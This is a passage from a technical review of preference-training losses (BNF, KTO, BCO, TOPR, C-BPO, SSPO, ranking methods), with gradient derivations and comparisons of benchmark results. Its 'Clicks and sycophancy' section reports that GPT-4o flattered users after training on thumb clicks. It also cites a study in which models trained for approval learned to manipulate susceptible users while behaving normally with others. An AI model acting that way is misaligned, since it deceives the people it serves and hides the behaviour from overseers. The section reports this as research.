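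$$f_i(y_i) = \min\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}},\,1\right), \qquad f_i(t) = \frac{1-f_i(y_i)}{1-p}\,\pi_\theta(t \mid x, y_{<i}) \quad \text{for every other token } t.$$

Suppose the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.4 and training has lowered it to 0.2. The target for that token is 0.5. The other tokens' probabilities now total 0.8, and the target scales them down to a total of 0.5 without changing their proportions.

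The target for the response's own token is never below its current probability. A good label therefore raises the token's probability towards the target, and a bad label lowers it, away from the target. As the token's probability approaches zero, so does its target, and the distance between them shrinks. Each update recalculates the target, then treats it as a fixed number.

### The push on a logit

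The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, as in the section on pairs. With respect to the logit of another token $k$, it is $-\pi_\theta(k)$. Because the target sums to one over the vocabulary, adding up these derivatives with the target as weights leaves a simple difference, probability minus target:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{BNF}}}{\partial z_k} = \frac{s}{|y|}\big[\pi_\theta(k) - f_i(k)\big].$$

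Inserting the target for the response's own token gives a push of size

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\times\begin{cases} p\,\dfrac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}} & \text{if } p < p_{\text{ref}}, \\[2mm] 1-p & \text{if } p \ge p_{\text{ref}}. \end{cases}$$

The two pieces meet at $p = p_{\text{ref}}$, where the push is largest, and the push falls linearly on either side. The table shows the push on a rejected token that has probability 0.4 under the reference model, before dividing by length.

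| Current probability | Push under the naive loss | Push under BNF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

A little algebra makes BNF easier to compare with other losses. Its update for each token is the naive update multiplied by

$$w = \min\left(1,\; \frac{p/(1-p)}{p_{\text{ref}}/(1-p_{\text{ref}})}\right),$$

which is the token's odds under the trained model divided by its odds under the reference model, with a ceiling of 1. At a probability of 0.2, the odds have fallen from 0.667 to 0.25, so $w$ is 0.375, and multiplying the naive push of 0.8 by 0.375 gives 0.3. The formula also shows that BNF needs only one number per training token from the reference model. A developer can calculate these numbers once and then remove the reference model from memory.

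Under BNF, the push on a rejected token never quite reaches zero, but it fades quickly enough that the token's probability falls much more slowly than under the naive loss. Suppose each update moves the token's logit by 0.1 times the push, and there are so many alternatives that their logits barely move. After 100 updates, the token's probability falls from 0.4 to about 0.00006 under the naive loss and to 0.065 under BNF. After 1,000 updates, it is below $10^{-40}$ under the naive loss and about 0.007 under BNF.

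AdamW, which Mao and colleagues used, can partly undo this slowdown if the pushes on all tokens shrink together, but some tokens are still pushed harder than others.

### Where the removed probability goes

When BNF pushes down the logit of a rejected token, it pushes up the logits of all the other tokens. The upward pushes add up to the size of the downward push, and each is proportional to that token's current probability. If the rejected token has a probability of 0.4 and three alternatives have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the push on the rejected token is −0.6 and the pushes on the alternatives are +0.3, +0.2 and +0.1.

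These unequal increases favour whichever alternative is already most likely. By the time the rejected token's probability has fallen to 0.04, the alternatives are at about 0.62, 0.25 and 0.09, so the most likely one has doubled and the least likely has fallen slightly. Equal increases would have kept the alternatives in proportion, at 0.48, 0.32 and 0.16.

The naive loss produces the same unequal shift, since BNF multiplies the naive loss's update by the same number, $w$, for every logit at that position. For one token taken alone, the logits therefore follow the same path under BNF as under the naive loss, but more slowly once the token falls below its reference probability. PMPO has a similar problem without its KL term, and BNF has no term that pulls the alternatives back towards the reference model.

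### Why the target needs its second part

The target would be simpler if it were $\min(p/p_{\text{ref}}, 1)$ for the response's own token and zero for all the others. It would no longer sum to one, and the push below the reference probability would become

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\; p\,\frac{1-p}{p_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The only change is that $1-p$ replaces $1-p_{\text{ref}}$, which turns the straight line into part of a parabola that peaks at $p = 0.5$. For a rejected token with a reference probability of 0.8, the push would start at 0.20, rise to 0.31 as the token's probability fell to 0.5, and return to 0.20 only when the probability reached 0.2. With the full target, the push at those three probabilities is 0.20, 0.125 and 0.05.

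The simplified curve peaks at 0.5 only when the reference probability is above 0.5, according to the formula Mao and colleagues give, though they describe it as peaking at 0.5 instead of at the reference probability. For the token that started at 0.4, the simplified push is 0.6 at the start, 0.4 at a probability of 0.2 and 0.096 at 0.04, so it still weakens as the probability falls.

The second part of the target matters most for tokens the reference model is confident about. If the reference probability is 0.99, the simplified push would grow about 25-fold, from 0.01 to 0.25, as the token's probability falls to 0.5 during training. Such tokens are common in text that a model has written itself. The argument for the second part is based on these curves, since Mao and colleagues don't report a training run without it.

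The full target makes BNF slow to correct a confident mistake, because the push on a token can't exceed $1 - p_{\text{ref}}$ once the token is at or below its reference probability. With the step size used above, lowering a token from 0.99 to 0.5 takes about 5,500 updates under BNF and about 1,000 under the naive loss. The same limit protects correct tokens that appear in a rejected response.

### Chosen tokens and conflicting labels

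When a chosen token's probability $p$ is above its reference probability, BNF's push on the token is $1-p$, the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. BNF therefore adds no limit to how far the probability of a good response can rise.

When a token's probability is below its reference probability, BNF reduces the push on it as much for chosen tokens as for rejected ones. A chosen token whose probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.04 gets an upward push of 0.06, compared with 0.96 under fine-tuning. Mao and colleagues do this on purpose because they consider such examples outdated. Reducing the push makes sense for a rejected token, which has already fallen, but a chosen token that has fallen is the kind that most needs raising. KTO makes the same choice for whole responses, and both choices can be defended on the grounds that some of these labels are wrong.

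Conflicting labels also have the same effect as in KTO. At any given probability, a good label and a bad label on the same response push equally hard in opposite directions, so training follows the majority label, however small the majority.

BNF also has no equivalent of KTO's weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, which correct for an excess of one label. A developer could add such a weight but would then have to choose its value.

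### The one-token example again

In the arithmetic example from the section on pairs, a correct and an incorrect solution differ only in the last token, "8" or "7". Suppose the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.4, and training on both responses has moved "8" to 0.8 and "7" to 0.05. The combined upward push on "8" is now about a quarter of its initial size, and the combined downward push on "7" is one eighth. DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ would still have 86% of its initial push. BNF slows down here without a $\beta$ to set, and because it measures each token separately, it can also train on two very different essays without stopping early.

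The two responses push the five shared tokens equally in opposite directions, so the pushes cancel. If the responses had different lengths, the pushes would cancel only partly, because each token of the shorter response carries more weight.

When a response is labelled on its own, there is no paired response to cancel part of the push on its tokens. Suppose the dataset contains only the wrong solution, and both models give its six tokens the probabilities that Mao and colleagues use in their illustration: 0.35, 0.8, 0.93, 0.85, 0.69 and 0.05. Before the division by length, the pushes are 0.65, 0.20, 0.07, 0.15, 0.31 and 0.95. Only 41% of the total falls on the wrong "7". The rest lowers the probabilities of the tokens in "First 3 + 5 =", which contains no mistake.

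The second response in a pair therefore shows which tokens make a response bad, and BNF's limit on the push on each token doesn't provide that information. Without pairs, a model trained with BNF can learn it only from other examples in which the same tokens appear in good responses.

### The test on mathematics

Mao and colleagues tested whether BNF avoids the collapse that they attribute to DPO on mathematical data. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MetaMath, a synthetic dataset of 395,000 mathematics problems with answers. Each fine-tuned model then wrote 16 responses to each of 12,800 MetaMath prompts, and they kept up to four correct and four incorrect responses per prompt. They used these responses to train each model separately with DPO, BNF and Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which they describe as DPO plus a term that raises the likelihood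 of the chosen response.

Mao and colleagues measured accuracy on GSM8K every 200 training steps. With DPO, accuracy rose slightly at first and then fell sharply on both models. CPO and BNF avoided this sharp drop. The paper presents the results as curves without exact figures.

The experiment supports the claim that BNF is stable on this kind of data. It is weaker evidence for the paper's explanation of DPO's failure, that one fixed $\beta$ can't suit both similar and dissimilar pairs. The paper doesn't report varying $\beta$ in this test. The test also used learning rates that an earlier search had selected for BNF, so a lower rate might have delayed or prevented DPO's decline.

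CPO's stability suggests another possible explanation for DPO's failure, which is that the likelihood of correct solutions fell. CPO also lowers the likelihood of rejected responses through a contrastive loss, but it has an extra term that keeps raising the likelihood of chosen ones. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a compatible result on a toy task with four prompts and four possible responses to each. Plain DPO failed to suppress some responses outside the training data, while DPO with an added likelihood term behaved better.

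*Rethinking DPO* attributes the problem to a different quantity, the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ in the gradient of DPO's loss with respect to the rejected response's probability. This factor grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. But training doesn't adjust probabilities directly. For a one-token response, the probability $p$ changes with its logit at the rate $p(1-p)$, and multiplying this by $1/p$ gives $1-p$, the familiar push on the logit, which never exceeds 1. The paper's proposed remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with that of a mixture distribution. It also did better than DPO on the toy task, but it still needs pairs.

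### A similar brake for whole responses

No independent test of BNF seems to have appeared. The closest evidence comes from *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025), whose method, TOPR, limits the push on whole responses in a related way. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that changes each response's log-likelihood in proportion to its reward. It works well when the model has just written the responses, because a response that has become unlikely then rarely appears in the data. In a fixed dataset, a bad response keeps appearing however unlikely it has become, and REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 becomes the naive loss.

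TOPR multiplies the update for each bad response by

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the model that generated the data. If a bad response has become a tenth as likely as it was under $\mu$, its update has a tenth of the weight. Le Roux and colleagues argue that this weight must be free to fall all the way to zero, since any fixed minimum would eventually ruin the model, as the naive loss does.

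One experiment trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K problems and tracked accuracy as the model moved further from the one that had produced the data. Accuracy fell substantially with the naive loss and stopped improving with PPO. DPO did better than both but remained well below TOPR. These results support the idea that bad responses are useful when their push fades. They also suggest that DPO's collapse in the MetaMath test doesn't happen in all math training.

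TOPR and BNF can differ greatly on long responses. If every token of a 200-token response falls to 97% of its original probability, the whole response becomes about 0.002 times as likely, and TOPR nearly stops lowering it. BNF still lowers the tokens at nearly full strength, with a weight of 0.94 on a token that started at 0.5. If instead one token falls from 0.4 to 0.004 and the rest don't change, TOPR reduces the push on the whole response to a hundredth, while BNF reduces it only for that token and keeps lowering the others at full strength.

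Unlike BNF, TOPR gives good responses full weight however unlikely they have become, so the model can still learn them. Le Roux and colleagues found that truncated importance sampling, which applies the weight above to both good and bad responses, could learn more slowly than TOPR and was more sensitive to the mix of data. The simplified form of BNF, without the second part of the target, is truncated importance sampling applied token by token, and the full form differs only in using odds instead of probabilities. A version of BNF that reduces the weight only on rejected tokens might therefore work better, but Mao and colleagues did not test one.

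### Settings and scale

Mao and colleagues present BNF as having no extra settings to tune, and the formula has none. They still searched over three batch sizes and four learning rates, and chose a different learning rate for each of their three models. They report that one training run on Llama took 30 GPU-hours and that all the runs on that model took 600, enough for about 20 runs.

The learning rate also plays part of the role of $\beta$ in DPO, because it affects how far training moves the model. When Mao and colleagues raised it from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ on Llama, the length-corrected win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 51.6% to 54.8%, but accuracy on the CRUX programming test fell from 38.0% to 35.4%. Although they describe BNF as stable across these rates, a 2.6-point drop is large enough to matter to a developer who cares about reasoning.

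Implementations should start from the formula, because the code printed in the paper omits the leading minus sign. Minimising the code's output as written would make bad responses more likely and good ones less likely.

All the published results come from three open models available by mid-2024: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. Mao and colleagues are unsure whether BNF would remain stable on models of 30 billion parameters or more. They also suggest adding a pairwise term, which might improve performance and stability.

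## How well single labels work compared with pairs

Most studies that compare single labels with pairs take existing comparisons and split each pair into one good and one bad response, so the model still trains on two answers to every prompt. A few keep only one response per prompt. Even fewer use labels that real users gave while using a product, although such labels are the main reason for wanting these methods. A loss can do well on split pairs and still fail on user feedback, because the labels in the two datasets mean different things.

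### What each form of feedback reveals

A label depends on the response, but also on the prompt and on the person who gives it. Suppose a rater approves a response with probability

$$p(\text{good} \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - c\big),$$

where $c$ is the standard that this rater applies to this prompt. In a comparison, the same rater judges two answers to the same prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other removes $c$, in the same way that DPO removes $\beta \log Z(x)$.

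Take a response with a reward of 1.5 and a worse one with a reward of 0.5.

| Rater | Approves the better response | Approves the worse response | Prefers the better response in a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, $c = 0$ | 82% | 62% | 73% |
| Strict, $c = 2$ | 38% | 18% | 73% |

The lenient rater approves the worse response more often than the strict rater approves the better one. If the strict rater sees only the better response and the lenient rater sees only the worse one, their labels favour the worse response 39% of the time and the better one 14% of the time. Otherwise both responses get the same label.

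Differences in raters' strictness average out when many raters each label a random set of responses, but differences in prompt difficulty do not, because each response answers only its own prompt. The best answer a model can give to a hard legal question may get a thumbs-down, while a mediocre answer to an easy question gets a thumbs-up. KTO and BCO would then make the legal answer less likely, even if every alternative were worse.

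One advantage of labels is that they show whether a response is good enough. A rater can label two wrong solutions to a mathematics problem as bad, whereas a comparison between them still produces a winner, and DPO will raise that solution's likelihood relative to the other's.

Neither a label nor a single comparison shows how much better one response is than another. Two responses scored 9 and 2 out of 10 give the same comparison as two scored 9 and 8.5. Repeating the comparison with many raters would show the size of the gap, since a larger majority implies a larger difference in reward, but most datasets record each comparison once. Scores record the size of the gap, but they again depend on how strict each rater is, so one rater's 7 may be another's 9.

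Splitting a preference pair into two single labels adds no information, because the two labels are always opposite. Each label still records whether an answer was better or worse than another answer to the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty doesn't affect the label. Such data is much cleaner than a log of clicks.

### Splitting pairs into single labels

The case for single labels began with KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models, four from the Pythia family (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three from the Llama family (7 to 30 billion), on the same human comparisons. DPO used the responses in pairs, and KTO used them one at a time. GPT-4 then judged the models' answers against the responses used as targets for supervised fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that step, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly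 at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and did not differ significantly from DPO on Pythia.

These results are less favourable to single labels than they first appear. Without supervised fine-tuning, models trained with DPO rambled and invented whole conversations, so KTO's lead in that setting may reflect how well it tolerates skipping that stage. The ties on smaller models are also weak evidence, because two methods that both have little effect will look equal. In a related experiment on the same models, DPO and the other preference methods added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning up to 7 billion parameters.

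KTO had a stronger result when it and DPO were each used to train Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback. KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, compared with 40.0% for DPO, and 52.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44.1%. The two methods scored within a point of each other on tests of general knowledge and programming.

BCO came closer to a tie with DPO. In their 2024 preprint, Jung and colleagues trained each of two models on each of two sets of comparisons, and BCO's loss with its shifted baseline beat DPO in two of the four combinations. KTO did worse in the same experiment, and on Anthropic-HH, a collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, it achieved only about half of DPO's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. The 2025 version of the paper again reports that BCO performs on par with DPO on paired data.

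KTO mostly scored below DPO in later comparisons on chat tests. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, it trailed by 15 points on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 2 points with Mistral-7B-Instruct. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) reports a gap of almost 9 points on AlpacaEval 2, again with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. KTO did better in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which gave each method only 10% of UltraFeedback, about 6,100 pairs.

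| Study and starting model | Test | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues, Mistral-7B | Win rate against fine-tuning targets | 60.0% | 65.2% |
| Mao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard, length-corrected | 60.4% | 45.4% |
| Mao and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard, length-corrected | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Tang and Feng, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 41.2% | 32.6% |
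| Lee and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct, 10% of pairs | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 10% of pairs | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 13.0% | 16.7% |

Noise in the data may explain part of this pattern. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected DPO to work better when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to work better otherwise. Consistent with this, DPO led in the experiments by Mao and colleagues and by Tang and Feng, where a reward model scored the responses. A reward model's scores vary less than the judgements of a crowd of people, and they can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that the amount of data matters too.

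Tuning is another possible cause. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's. Their own comparisons across model sizes used DPO's default rate for both methods, which probably put KTO at a disadvantage. The KTO models that Mao and colleagues tested came from a separate search over settings, so a poor learning rate is less likely to explain the 15-point gap.

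BNF used the same split responses as KTO and scored 54.8% on Arena-Hard with Llama, 9 points above KTO and 6 below DPO, so KTO's weak results do not mean that splitting pairs is harmful in itself. With Mistral, BNF beat DPO by 35.2% to 29.8%, and with Gemma-2-9B the two were nearly level at 77.5% and 77.3%. A loss for single responses can therefore compete with DPO on this kind of data, but how it compares depends heavily on the starting model.

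### One response per prompt

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO depended on having both responses from each pair by discarding increasing shares of the desirable responses before training Llama-7B. With 90% of them removed, there was one desirable response for every ten undesirable ones, and most undesirable responses were no longer paired. They raised the weight on desirable responses to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still matched or beat DPO trained on the full set of pairs, although DPO is not a strong baseline for a Llama model of this size.

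Training Zephyr-β-SFT using KTO with exactly one response per prompt halved the data and lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 50.0% on GSM8K and from 52.6% to 49.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Both scores were still well above DPO's. The GSM8K scores in this experiment are all multiples of half a point, which would fit a sample of 200 questions. If so, the 3.5-point drop is a difference of seven questions.

A second test used OpenAssistant, a dataset with several independently written replies to each prompt. Keeping one reply per prompt removed 72% of the training data. Mistral-7B trained with KTO on the remaining data won 63.1% of comparisons with the fine-tuning targets, while KTO on all the replies won 65.2% and DPO won 60.0%. The 90% confidence intervals extend almost 4 points either side of each figure, so they overlap. KTO did about as well as DPO here with far less data, but the experiment doesn't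 establish that it did better.

Mao and colleagues varied the share of pairs more gradually. They took the preference data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, randomly removed either the chosen or the rejected response from some of the pairs, and trained with BNF on what remained. The second column of the table comes from this procedure.

| Pairs left intact | Responses left | WildBench score | Arena-Hard win rate | Arena-Hard, length-corrected |
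|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no preference training | – | 29.2 | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| 0% | 50% | 36.0 | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 36.2 | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 36.7 | 51.4% | 53.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 37.5 | 52.1% | 54.8% |

With no pairs left, BNF kept 82% of the full improvement on WildBench and 77% of the improvement in the Arena-Hard win rate, and its mathematics scores did not fall. The steady rise across all four rows is more convincing than any single step, because neighbouring rows are too close to separate with confidence. Tang and Feng report 95% intervals of about ±2 points on Arena-Hard, though with a different judge.

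The missing fifth can't be attributed to the lack of pairs, because removing one response from every pair also halves the amount of training text and, at a fixed batch size, the number of updates per pass through the data. The experiment needs another run that keeps both responses for half of the prompts, so that it has as many responses as the unpaired run. If the two runs scored about the same, the smaller amount of data would be the likely cause of the missing fifth.

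Even this control would leave some doubt, since it halves the number of different prompts. With a fixed number of responses, a dataset without pairs covers twice as many prompts as one made entirely of pairs. A developer who has the budget for 60,000 responses must choose between 60,000 prompts with one response each and 30,000 with two. Comparing those two datasets would show which works better in practice, but would not isolate the effect of pairing.

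Mao and colleagues describe the masking as a simulation that may not reflect real applications. One reason is that each response in this dataset was labeled as either the best or the worst of five answers to its prompt, and it kept that label when its partner was removed. Hard and easy prompts were therefore equally likely to keep a good response. In real feedback, most bad labels would go to responses to hard prompts.

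### Tests with mismatched prompts

Jung and colleagues tested what happens when the two labels come from different kinds of prompt. They took good responses mainly from ShareGPT, a collection of open-ended chats, and bad responses mainly from FLAN, a collection of language tasks with short instructions. The remaining prompts each had one good and one bad response. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B, a small language model, varying the proportion of these shared prompts.

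When only a quarter of the data came from shared prompts, KTO and BCO without its importance weights made the model worse on FLAN tasks than it was before preference training. Most FLAN responses were labeled bad, and the weights are meant to prevent this failure. With them, BCO kept the model better than the starting model at every proportion of shared-prompt data.

In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues imitated a deployed product using UltraFeedback, which contains answers from several models with scores for helpfulness. They took one model's answers at a time and counted a score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, labels were fairly evenly split for open-ended chats, but FLAN and question-answering prompts had far fewer thumbs-up.

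KTO failed to improve StableLM on two of the three datasets that Jung and colleagues built this way, but it did not fail in the same way on the larger Mistral-7B. On the GPT-3.5-Turbo data, StableLM trained with the plain classifier loss had a win rate of 12.2% against GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. The win rate rose to 13.8% with a shifted baseline, 14.8% with weighted prompts, and 16.2% with both. Jung and colleagues compared only methods for single labels in this experiment, though they could have run DPO on pairs because UltraFeedback also holds other models' answers to the same prompts.

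The 2025 version of BCO moved a little closer to real use by training on queries from real users, but the judgements were still annotations on a five-point scale. Annotators read each response they rate, whereas users of a product choose when to click and may do so for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Other people's writing as negative feedback

Personalisation is another source of unpaired data. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, wanted a model to write like a particular user. They treated the user's own texts as good responses and other users' texts as bad ones. Nobody had rated the texts, and each answered a different prompt, so DPO could not use them directly.

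Treating other people's writing as bad creates an obvious problem, because most of it is perfectly good. Two people who write product reviews share grammar, vocabulary and an idea of what a review is. Ma and colleagues' method, C-BPO, corrects for this by assuming that the other users' texts are a mixture. A fraction $\alpha$ resembles what the target user would write, and the rest differs from it. If $\ell^-$ is the loss for treating a text as bad, its average over the mixture is

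$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell^-] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{similar}}[\ell^-] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{different}}[\ell^-].$$

The target user's own texts can stand in for the similar part. Rearranging then gives the loss on the part that is really different:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{different}}[\ell^-] \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell^-] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell^-]}{1-\alpha}.$$

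If $\alpha$ is 0.4 and the two averages on the right are 0.9 and 1.2, the corrected loss is (0.9 − 0.48)/0.6 = 0.70. C-BPO sets the corrected loss to zero if it is negative, to prevent overfitting, and adds it to the usual loss on the target user's texts. The subtraction gives an extra upward push to whatever the target user and the others have in common, which offsets the downward push from the others' texts.

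Ma and colleagues tested the method with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on five writing tasks. The table shows ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the user wrote.

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic writing | Headlines | Scholarly titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
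| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| CoPE, which uses DPO | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO did worse than imitating the user, so the uncorrected negatives were harmful. CoPE builds pairs by sampling a worse response from the model for each of the user's texts. C-BPO beat CoPE on every task by this measure, and on nine of ten scores across this measure and a second one based on the longest shared sequence of words.

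The results depend on how different the other users are from the target user. KTO and BCO did clearly worse when Ma and colleagues chose other users whose writing resembled the target user's, and they did not beat supervised fine-tuning even with the most dissimilar users. C-BPO beat fine-tuning in every case, and its gains were largest when the users differed most. It needs a suitable $\alpha$, which Ma and colleagues estimate from numerical representations of the users' texts. It also needs access to other people's raw writing, which raises privacy problems. The experiment concerns style and word choice, so it is weak evidence on whether thumbs-down clicks would help a general assistant.

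### Clicks and sycophancy

Approval from users can also reward the wrong behaviour. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing too readily. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Because the update combined several changes, the account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the clicks.

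In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same risk with simulated users. Models trained to win users' approval learned manipulative behaviour. When only some users were susceptible, the models could learn to manipulate those users and behave normally with the others, which makes the problem hard to detect from an average score.

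A better baseline would not stop single labels from rewarding flattery. KTO, BCO and DRO estimate whether a response did better than expected, and a flattering response that earns more approval than expected counts as better under all three. Pairs don't automatically solve the problem either, since a user who enjoys flattery will also choose the more flattering of two answers. Commissioned comparisons may still be safer, because the rater is usually not the person being flattered, sees a less flattering alternative and can follow instructions about what counts as a good answer.

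### A few pairs and many unlabelled responses

Developers can train on both pairs and single responses. Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), a method from Lee and colleagues, uses a small number of pairs to set a baseline and then estimates the missing labels for a large number of unlabeled responses.

SSPO uses SimPO's reward, which is based on the average log-probability per token. During training, it estimates the distribution of rewards for chosen responses and for rejected ones, then finds the threshold that would misclassify the fewest responses. It treats unlabelled responses above the threshold as good and those below it as bad. The loss treats each one as if it had won or lost against an imaginary response whose reward is exactly at the threshold.

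Early in training the threshold is unreliable because the two distributions overlap, so SSPO starts with all the weight on the real pairs. This weight then shrinks towards the pairs' share of the data. With 611 pairs and 20,786 unlabelled responses, that share is about 3%.

Those 611 pairs are 1% of UltraFeedback, and the unlabelled responses came from UltraChat, a dataset made for supervised fine-tuning. With this mixture, Mistral-7B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The best competing method reached 18.2% with the same pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. Lee and colleagues cite a cost of \$10 to \$30 per expert comparison. At that price, 611 pairs would cost about \$6,000 to \$18,000, and ten times as many up to about \$180,000.

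The advantage was smaller on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With 1% of the pairs, SSPO scored 14.8% and the best competitor scored 14.9%. With 10%, SSPO led with 20.7% against 16.7%.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the guessed labels. A model could improve just by imitating UltraChat's responses, which are detailed and well organised. In one example from the paper, the trained model's instructions for sewing on a button have the same list of materials and numbered steps as a similar UltraChat response. Lee and colleagues say the starting models had already learned from UltraChat, which makes imitation a less complete explanation. However, the main comparison does not include a run that continues supervised fine-tuning on the same responses.

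A toy experiment by Lee and colleagues also suggests that SSPO can draw on something other than the labels. The task was to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest. In the noisiest version, they swapped the labels of half the pairs, so the labels contained no information about which word was better. SSPO was nevertheless right 75.7% of the time with ten such pairs, but only 56.3% with 100. The small language model in the experiment may already have favoured short words, in which case the guessed labels would have reinforced that tendency. The same mechanism could also reinforce a tendency that is wrong.

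### Rankings of several responses

Some datasets contain more than two responses per prompt. If a rater sees five responses, picking the best has 5 possible outcomes, ordering the best two has 20 and ranking all five has 120, whereas comparing two responses has only 2. Tang and Feng ask whether training can use this extra information. Their framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), inserts DPO's implicit rewards into a statistical model of how people choose from a set.

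They test two such models, multinomial logit and Mallows-RMJ. The multinomial logit model uses a softmax over the rewards, as the Plackett–Luce model in the background section does. Mallows-RMJ uses only the order of the responses, and multiplies the probability of being chosen by a fixed number $\phi$ between 0 and 1 for each place further down the order. With three responses and $\phi = 0.5$, the probabilities are 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143, no matter how much better the best response is than the others.

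In training, Tang and Feng replace this strict order with a smooth approximation. For a pair, the loss becomes

$$-\log\phi(x)\;\sigma\big(\beta(h_l - h_w)\big).$$

The factor $-\log\phi(x)$ gives more weight to prompts with more consistent preferences. Updates are largest when the two log-ratios are equal and shrink as they move apart in either direction. A pair that has moved far in the wrong direction therefore has less influence on training. The same happens to a single response in KTO, whereas DPO would keep updating on the pair.

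The experiments used UltraFeedback prompts and new responses, with a reward model in place of human raters. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| Method and feedback | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two of five | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
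| Multinomial logit, best of five | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% |
| Multinomial logit, top two of five | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

Breaking rankings into pairs did not help DPO. Ranking the top two of five responses implies seven pairs, but DPO trained on all seven did worse than ordinary DPO on every test. Many of these pairs contain responses of similar quality, and DPO treats a narrow win the same as a clear one. Extra comparisons are not always harmful, though. Chen and colleagues found almost no difference between training DPO on one pair per prompt and on all six pairs from four responses.

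Most of the improvement over DPO came from the loss function rather than the rankings. On the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 score, the best method beat DPO by 12.8 points, and Mallows-RMJ trained on pairs alone beat it by 8.5. After the correction for length, the best method led DPO by less than a point, so longer answers may explain much of the gain. SimPO, which also uses only pairs, had the highest length-corrected score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at 44.2%. On the same measure, DPO beat the best ranking method on Gemma-2-9B, 58.0% to 55.6%, but the ranking method beat DPO on Mistral-7B, 29.6% to 23.3%.

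Longer rankings brought little further benefit. With five responses per prompt, ordering the top one, two, three or four gave uncorrected win rates of 51.2%, 53.0%, 52.6% and 51.1%, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places in a ranking are harder to judge and so add noise. Training on five responses per prompt took 3.5 hours, against 2.3 hours for pairs, regardless of how many places the ranking covered.

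## Why the likelihood of preferred responses can fall

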